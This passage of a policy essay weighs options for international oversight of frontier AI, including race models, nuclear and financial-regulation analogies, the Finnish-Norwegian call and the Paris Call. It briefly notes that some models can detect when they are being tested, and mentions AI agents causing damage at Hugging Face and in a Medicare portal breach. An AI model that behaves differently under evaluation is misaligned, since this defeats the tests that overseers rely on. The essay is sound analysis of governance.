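Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested pledging and review in a laboratory game. Players agreed on a common goal, pledged contributions to a pot and then decided what to put in. Everyone received a substantial payout if the pot was big enough, and only a few chips if it wasn't, but the players knew only a range for the required amount (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). When players could review one another's pledges, they set higher targets and pledged more, but they did not contribute more. This is only suggestive, because the players were volunteers playing for small sums, not governments. But AI companies' voluntary safety commitments work in much the same way, so the experiment is a reason to doubt that review alone would improve more than the wording of those commitments.

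*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) found that states can coordinate fairly easily to avoid a catastrophe when they know where the danger begins and the loss would be large. If they don't know where it begins, coordination usually collapses, because each state can hope that going a little further will do no harm. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system. Governments could agree on a red line and coordinate around it, but a state that crossed it slightly might suffer no harm, which would make the next crossing easier.

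William Nordhaus proposed climate clubs to deal with free riding. Members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. *Earth stewardship* compares this with Montreal's trade restrictions. In Nordhaus's 2015 model, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in most countries if the carbon price was moderate. But *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game, so a club can still fail if too few countries expect others to join.

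An AI club could share chips, cloud computing and access to its markets among countries whose developers follow common safety rules. It would need few members, and exclusion would be expensive for the countries left out. But a penalty large enough to make countries accept a moderate carbon price may not make them give up a chance at military dominance. A club without China would probably become an alliance against China, and the race would continue between two blocs.

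### Does sharing the risk make restraint easier?

A country that burns coal gets the energy and bears only a small part of the damage, much of which comes decades later. A developer that lost control of a very powerful AI system, however, could be among the first victims, along with its own country. Several writers think this makes restraint easier with AI than with emissions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating, because if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control. They call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one to hold back.

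*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a game in which two countries each get 5 if neither races. If one races alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, so a country that trusts its rival not to race has no reason to race itself. Shared risk can also make restraint the better choice in the ten-state game. Suppose that defecting still brings 6 but also carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which the state loses 40. The expected loss is 4, so defecting is worth 2, while holding back is worth 3. If the chance of disaster is 5%, defecting is worth 4 and is again the better choice.

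Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a more detailed version for two states. In one case, two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about who would win and a 15% chance of disaster if a racing state wins. By the paper's formulas, both states race if the harm from a disaster is less than about 0.8 times the value of winning. Between about 0.8 and 2.2 times, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 2.2 times, each state does better to pause even if the other races. If the uncertainty halves, so that racing gives a surer advantage, the two thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9.

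Most people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as any victory is good, so on these figures states ought to pause. But the paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, of *Against racing to AGI* and of the paper with Rendall, so the three are not independent. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have framed the problem both ways. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, uses the pessimistic comparison in its title, whereas *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Root (2026), finds that adding existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

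Sceptics can reply that leaders act on the risk they perceive. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, but much of their evidence is open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024, and they accept that competition still dominates. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post that argues against this kind of pessimism, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful".

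Shared risk also doesn't prevent a race if losing looks almost as bad as disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster ruins everyone, including the winner, but bitter rivals still give up most of their safety. Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result mainly because they allow disaster to be much worse than defeat. That seems right for extinction, but a government that regards foreign domination as the end of the nation may see defeat as nearly as bad.

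One party's restraint may also reduce the total risk only slightly. If only one of the five developers in the earlier calculation cuts its risk from 5% to 1%, the total falls from 22.6% to 19.4%. That developer bears all the losses from slowing down, while its four rivals get the same extra safety without slowing down, which is the free-rider problem again. Many of AI's harms also fall on parties other than those that cause them. Australia's government had to deal with the breach of its Medicare portal, although an American company ran the agent. The argument from shared risk is strongest for a loss of control that nobody could contain, and much weaker for misuse and ordinary accidents.

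Companies have less to lose from an AI disaster than the public does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either can happen. In the simplest version of the model, the firms do better by both slowing down than by both racing only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds the extra yearly profit growth it brings. If racing made profits grow ten percentage points faster, the firms would therefore prefer it until the risk reached about 10% a year. They would take risks that the public would not accept because, in this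 model, they lose only their future profits.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information generally makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose once and can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh's more recent model is a better guide to a lasting agreement, because it lets each side respond to a breach when it sees one. It also fits a contest between two main players better than one among 200.

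If the risk is shared, evidence could change more for AI than it has for climate. In the emissions game, doubling the estimated benefit of each effort from 2 to 4 would still leave every state better off free riding, because the effort costs 5. In the restraint game with a shared disaster, persuading states that the risk was 10% rather than 5% would reverse their choice. The UN AI Panel's September brief gives no such estimate. Persuasive evidence that the risk was low would make breaking ranks more attractive, and even a state convinced that the risk was high would hold back only if it could verify that its rivals were doing the same.

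## From advice to authority over developers

A state that holds back in the AI race needs to know whether its rivals are holding back too, and it can't learn that from a scientific report or an alarm. The IPCC and the WHO can't inspect anything against a state's will, and neither has any authority over companies. A faithful copy of either would leave an AI developer free to refuse every request. So premise 4, that the copy is better than the alternatives, may hold when governments want advice or a warning, but it fails when they want to make a developer do something.

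Many people who start from climate or health therefore end up proposing another model. Hassabis wanted to begin with something like the IPCC and add an equivalent of the IAEA. Robinson and Üzümcü cited infectious diseases as a precedent, but Üzümcü used to run an organisation whose inspectors visit private chemical plants. Both signed the 2025 call for red lines. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, its signatories want a list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee them. They wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, and governments have not reached one.

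An argument that uses a new source case needs new evidence. Anyone who proposes inspections of AI companies has to argue for premises 1 to 3 again, using nuclear, financial or other history.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published a short statement with 20 other leaders. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

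- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

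The first request is odd, because only a government can make a test mandatory. In the third request, "enable verification" could mean hiring international inspectors or just setting common rules for national ones. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Its signatories also didn't ask anyone to stop or slow research.

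The 22 signatories represented 20 states, since two were Finnish and one was the president of the European Commission. Press reports often give the number of countries as 22. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Türkiye, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. The list remains open, and IPS Journal later reported support from more than 20 countries besides Finland and Norway, which suggests that a few more have joined, unless it was counting the original names loosely.

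The two most important absences are the United States and China, whose institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable models that the UN AI Panel counted for 2025. Stubb hoped to bring both governments in, and argued that guardrails would serve the interests of both. He released the call three days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Washington. DCNews, relaying an interview with Politico, reports that he warned of biological weapons designed with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and robots that can kill without a human command.

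Stubb said he preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Støre made the same comparison with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He also hoped that the G7, and Britain as chair of the G20 in 2027, would take up the subject, because the two groups are smaller and more focused than the UN.

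### What nuclear inspectors do

The IAEA opened in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and let the agency check. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, count and weigh the material, take samples, and compare the results with the operator's records. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They look for missing amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium.

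Under this system, inspectors missed a large secret programme in Iraq. They discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that the country had been working on a bomb, partly at sites it hadn't declared. In 1997 the agency's members agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and most states have accepted it.

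Inspectors who find a serious problem report it to the agency's board of 35 member states, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish anyone itself. In 1992 its samples showed that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning from the inspectors but couldn't agree on a response that worked.

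The evidence for premise 2 is therefore better on detection than on enforcement, as it was with the WHO. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states would have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Inspections probably helped, since a government that can trust its neighbour's declarations has less reason to want a bomb. American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also kept the number down, and nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

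For AI, the most useful part of the IAEA model is how it reaches companies. Governments sign treaties with the IAEA, and national law then requires the private firms that run nuclear plants to admit inspectors. An AI agency could work the same way. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also points out that the IAEA combines inspections with technical help, so member states get a benefit as well as scrutiny.

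### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require inspections in the five states that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967, which include the United States and China. These states voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some civilian sites. An AI agency on the same terms could not require inspections in the United States or China, where nearly all the leading developers work.

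Nuclear powers have accepted intrusive inspections mostly from each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. The treaty is a better precedent than the IAEA for a deal between the United States and China, but it took six years to negotiate and depended on two leaders who wanted it. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

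An agency would also find it harder to decide what to count. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are difficult to make, and making them leaves traces, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them onto a few drives. The nearest equivalent to nuclear material is the advanced chip. A handful of factories make these chips, and developers use them in very large numbers in data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and check how a developer had used them. However, 8 kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1970, whereas developers get more out of the same number of chips every year, so an agency would have to keep lowering any threshold based on computing power.

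The Finnish-Norwegian call refers instead to capability thresholds, which are closer to what people fear. To apply them, inspectors would have to test the models, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The best time to test is before release, when the model is its developer's most valuable secret.

Nuclear inspectors have another advantage because civilian and military uses often look different. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons generally need about 90%, so highly enriched uranium at an ordinary power station would be a clear warning sign. But an AI agent that finds security flaws to repair them has nearly the same abilities as one that exploits them. An inspector could confirm that a developer had such a system but would learn little about how people would use it.

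Inspecting AI developers could still be possible, but these differences mean that an AI agency would need different methods, and the IAEA's success would be only modest evidence that those methods will work. The nuclear timetable is also discouraging, since the treaty that gave the IAEA most of its inspection work took effect 17 years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953.

### Bodies that states built quickly

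According to an article in IPS Journal, governments should look at bodies they set up quickly in past crises, when officials started with what the new body had to do instead of waiting for a perfect institution. Examples include the International Energy Agency (IEA), with its emergency oil stocks, and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering.

Oil-buying countries formed the IEA because sellers had cut them off. The states that signed the Finnish-Norwegian call are in a similar position, since most of them import their advanced AI. Together, such countries could hold some computing power in reserve or agree on common terms for buying AI. But the IEA never had authority over oil producers, and a similar group of AI buyers would have none over developers.

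The Financial Action Task Force is more promising. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it published its first forty recommendations in less than a year. It has no treaty. Officials from other countries assess how well each government applies the recommendations, and the task force publishes a list of those with serious gaps. Banks elsewhere then treat business with a listed country as riskier, which costs that country money and gives its government a strong reason to change its laws.

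An AI version would judge governments on how well they supervise their developers. Assessors could ask whether a government tests advanced models before release, receives incident reports and can order a shutdown. Chip sellers and cloud companies might then take extra care with developers in countries that failed the assessment. The scheme would not need an international inspectorate and could start with a small group.

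The threat works best against countries that depend on the members, though. A small state needs to stay on good terms with American and European banks, but the United States would have much less to fear from an AI blacklist because the other members need its models and chips. The task force has also achieved less than its influence suggests. Most of the world has adopted laws based on its recommendations, yet in 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities were seizing less than 1% of the criminal money in the financial system. Governments could likewise pass the right laws for AI and still supervise badly.

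IPS Journal takes two further ideas from the OECD's convention against bribery. The convention's members approve each country's assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't veto the report on it, whereas any delegation at the IPCC can delay approval of a sentence. The convention also accepts different national laws if they achieve comparable results. This would suit AI, since the EU, the United States and China are unlikely ever to have the same laws.

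The article also argues that an AI body founded now would face a practical difficulty, because its members would have very different powers at home. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members are officials with much the same job in each country. Few countries have an AI ministry, and the ministries that do exist can't investigate or penalise companies. An AI body would therefore bring together a mix of diplomats, trade officials and computer scientists.

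Arrangements built quickly can also lose an essential member quickly. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15% through an OECD framework. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal as soon as he returned to office.

### National institutes and the Paris Call

Another candidate already exists. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said at the time that members would share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents, and make their technical work compatible. Members also make bilateral agreements. The Australian government says that under its agreement with Canada, the two countries exchange evaluation methods and do joint research on reducing the risks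 of advanced AI.

Unlike a new agency, the network already has people who have tested leading models. But it has no powers of its own, and China is not a member. Each institute can see only what its national law or its agreements with developers allow. If developers withdrew their cooperation, most institutes would have to work from the public versions of models.

The network may have gained a new role on 9 November 2026, when President Macron gathered about fifty participants for a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments. Signatories will draw on the network's work to build a common framework for evaluating models, and will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They will also strengthen early warning of serious incidents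 and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promise to give qualified independent experts access and to provide a means of interrupting their models. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

This is the most specific text that companies and governments have signed together so far. However, the official communiqué has no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the text lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

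The six states on Canada's list of the first signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did four civil society groups. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list, and neither are the United States, Britain and Japan, although the US Treasury secretary and the British and Japanese leaders attended the meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models, and Britain promised to put AI high on the agenda of its G20 presidency.

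| Model | Time to set up | How it checks | Pressure on those who refuse | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 4 years, and 17 to the main treaty | International inspectors | Referral to the Security Council | Exempts the strongest states |
| US-Soviet missile treaty | 6 years | Each side inspects the other | The other side can leave | Needs both governments to want it |
| IEA | About a year | Members review one another's oil stocks and plans | Little | Has no hold on producers |
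| Financial Action Task Force | Under a year to first standards | Officials from other countries | Public listing, which costs money | Weak against a country others depend on |
| Network of AI institutes | Already running | National testers, where developers or laws allow | None of its own | Without China, and without powers |

### One central body or several

The candidate bodies can coexist, so governments also have to decide how much to centralize. Cihon and colleagues looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes. Their strongest example in favor of a central body is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A single body is also easier to take part in, because small countries and civil society groups can follow one set of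 meetings but not ten in different cities.

Central bodies can also prevent conflicts between policies. For years, governments encouraged the use of HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer while trying to limit greenhouse gases under the climate treaties. No institution had the authority to resolve the conflict.

But big negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and it may not adapt if its mandate is fixed. Cihon and colleagues worry most about locking in a bad design. A prominent failure could discredit better proposals, and a useless body that survived could obstruct them.

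Having several bodies, however, lets powerful states choose the one that suits them. When developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property in a UN trade forum, rich countries moved the subject to another organisation and then to the WTO, where they got stronger rules. Leading AI companies could do the same by sending their best people to the forums they prefer.

The WTO is now a weaker example. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government can now avoid a binding ruling by filing an appeal that no one can hear. *Advancing a Global Framework* nevertheless recommends the WTO's binding arbitration as a model for AI disputes. The paper generally gives a better account of what each regime was designed to do than of how well it has worked. It takes compliance checks from the IAEA, scientific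 assessment from the IPCC, dispute settlement from the WTO and emergency rules from the WHO, and proposes a system centred on the UN. An organisation with the authority of all four would require more of states than any of them does, and three of the four have lost American membership or cooperation in some important respect.

Cihon and colleagues suggested watching whether separate efforts contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps unprompted. At the end of 2026, the signs are mixed. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from one to fifteen days, depending on the place and the danger, but the Paris signatories plan to use the institutes' network instead of duplicating it. The largest gap is still that no international body can inspect a developer.

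The two Paris declarations illustrate the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. In February 2025, 61 countries including China signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The more specific text of November 2026 had six signatories at first. Macron invited far fewer governments to the second meeting, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but some governments that attended didn't sign.

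For now, several narrow bodies look like the safer choice. They can start with the states that are willing, and the others could continue if one failed. A central agency would become more attractive if the United States and China agreed on what it should inspect.

### Washington and Beijing

That agreement is not close. At the General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The next day, the heads of three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for more than their government would accept: international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

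The administration prefers two other routes. The first is a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and oversight by company boards, which Trump and six technology chiefs signed on 29 September. The Associated Press describes it as a promise to "self-police". No court can enforce it, but it does include Google, Meta and xAI. The second route is direct talks with China. After Trump met Xi, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

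American officials favour this policy partly because they fear that binding rules would slow American companies while China carried on. A June 2026 executive order rejected "overly burdensome regulation", according to the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. Vice-President Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if governments stopped its creators from taking risks. Days after the General Assembly speech, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

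The fear of China is a good argument against unilateral restraint but a weak one against verification. As the Mail & Guardian's contributor points out, inspections are more useful to both sides if each suspects the other would cheat. The strength of the complaint about burdens depends on the rule. An obligation to warn the victims of an AI agent, for example, would be a very small burden for a careful company.

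Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the Security Council another reason: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Suleyman and Schmidt used almost the same premise in 2023 to argue for an international panel. That premise supports their conclusion at least as well as his, because governments learn about a technology partly by requiring access to it.

The case for direct talks is stronger, because a deal between these two governments would cover most frontier AI. It could include mutual inspections, as the missile treaty did. So far, however, they have agreed to notify each other and talk but not to verify compliance, and other countries have no part in the talks.

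China has expressed more support for global governance. It supports a central role for the UN, signed the 2025 Paris declaration, and in July 2025 proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its absence from the Finnish-Norwegian list suggests that its general support for the UN doesn't extend to every verification plan. The Mail & Guardian's contributor thinks China has strategic reasons to resist rules that others have shaped. China's proposed organisation could also compete with a UN body, even if that isn't the intention.

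*Advancing a Global Framework* shows what China might want in return for cooperation. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, produced it with Chinese companies and institutes as well as foreign academics. The paper criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. If Beijing demanded access to chips before allowing inspections, Washington would have to give up one of its main advantages before knowing whether the inspections worked.

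### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Some of the distrust concerns the companies. When the head of a leading AI firm asks for regulation, critics suspect that he wants rules his smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or a role in writing them. Promoting safety can also be good marketing. The Mail & Guardian's contributor takes these concerns seriously but doesn't think they justify having no rules.

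Whether rules would entrench the largest firms depends mainly on which developers the rules cover. A fixed testing cost of, say, $10 million would ruin a start-up but hardly affect a company that spends billions on a model. If testing is required only for models above a high threshold of capability or computing power, a start-up whose models fall below it doesn't pay. Public institutes could also do the testing at public expense, which would stop large companies from choosing their own examiners.

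Some rules favour one kind of company even with a threshold. The Paris signatories promised ways to interrupt their models, but a developer that publishes its weights can't interrupt other people's copies. Applied strictly, such a rule would end the publication of advanced models, which smaller firms and poorer countries rely on because they can run them cheaply. Mistral and Hugging Face, which both publish or host open models, signed anyway, perhaps because the text leaves the details open. Governments may still decide that some models are too dangerous to publish, but they should make that decision openly, not as a side effect of a rule about interrupting models.

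### Labour, inequality and poorer countries

Others object to what the proposed body would focus on. An IPS Journal article complains that the Security Council's September meeting dealt with loss of control and ignored jobs, discrimination, children's mental health and violence against women online. Bengio was the only speaker from outside government and industry, and none of the non-government speakers was a woman or came from the Global South or civil society. If catastrophe dominates the agenda, harms that people already suffer may get less money and attention.

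This can happen, but the forum is part of the explanation. The Security Council's mandate is peace and security, as IPS Journal acknowledges. The UN AI Panel covers the economy and human rights, and the International Labour Organization has worked on employment for a century. An inspection agency also has a good practical reason to be narrow. According to *Advancing a Global Framework*, an OECD monitor recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. A body responsible for all of them would have little time for the few laboratories where a severe loss of control might begin.

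An article in IPS Journal responds that putting everyone in charge leaves no one in charge. It supports the Finnish-Norwegian proposal but argues that the evaluations should consider effects on people, and it calls for mandatory risk registries. A tester could reasonably check a model for discrimination as well as hacking ability, but testing can't settle who should share in the profits of automation. That would still need tax and labour policy.

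The case for poorer countries is stronger. Most of them buy advanced AI rather than make it, yet the Mail & Guardian's contributor expects them to bear a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. They have fewer regulators and less computing power to protect themselves, and a system designed by the largest powers and companies could easily overlook them. Priorities for African governments therefore include mandatory incident reports, evaluators with real access, money for regulators, and a formal say for countries without leading AI laboratories.

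Much of this doesn't require a world regulator. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small office in the UN Secretariat. The panel and the dialogue now exist, but they give poorer countries information and a chance to be heard, not resources.

States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. The Finnish-Norwegian text includes a promise to avoid widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, but no fund and no duty to share. A bargain like the nuclear one would be harder to strike for AI because poorer countries have few developers to inspect, so the powers that want an agency need their consent less.

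### National law instead

Some critics who want tougher control of AI companies think an international body is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that people are losing control of companies, not of a technology. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he believes a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by holding developers liable. He says prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

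Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, also starts with national action. He wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to hold companies liable and their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. He would also halt the most dangerous work, particularly on AI systems that improve themselves.

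National law is clearly faster, and an international agency would need it anyway, since inspectors can enter a private laboratory only if the law lets them. National law is weakest when the developer is abroad and the model is not for sale. The system that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype, so a European ban on selling it would have changed nothing. The American government could have required tests before OpenAI ran it, but other governments could only have put pressure on the company.

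They do have some means of pressure. A country can make access to its market depend on what a developer does inside its laboratories, including with models the developer never sells. The Mail & Guardian's contributor also lists public contracts, subsidies and access to energy and research facilities. The states that signed the Finnish-Norwegian call could set a common condition, such as testing by an institute in the network, without waiting for a UN agency. Washington might retaliate, as Trump threatened to do with tariffs in August 2025 over foreign digital taxes and rules, but twenty governments with the same condition would be harder to punish than one.
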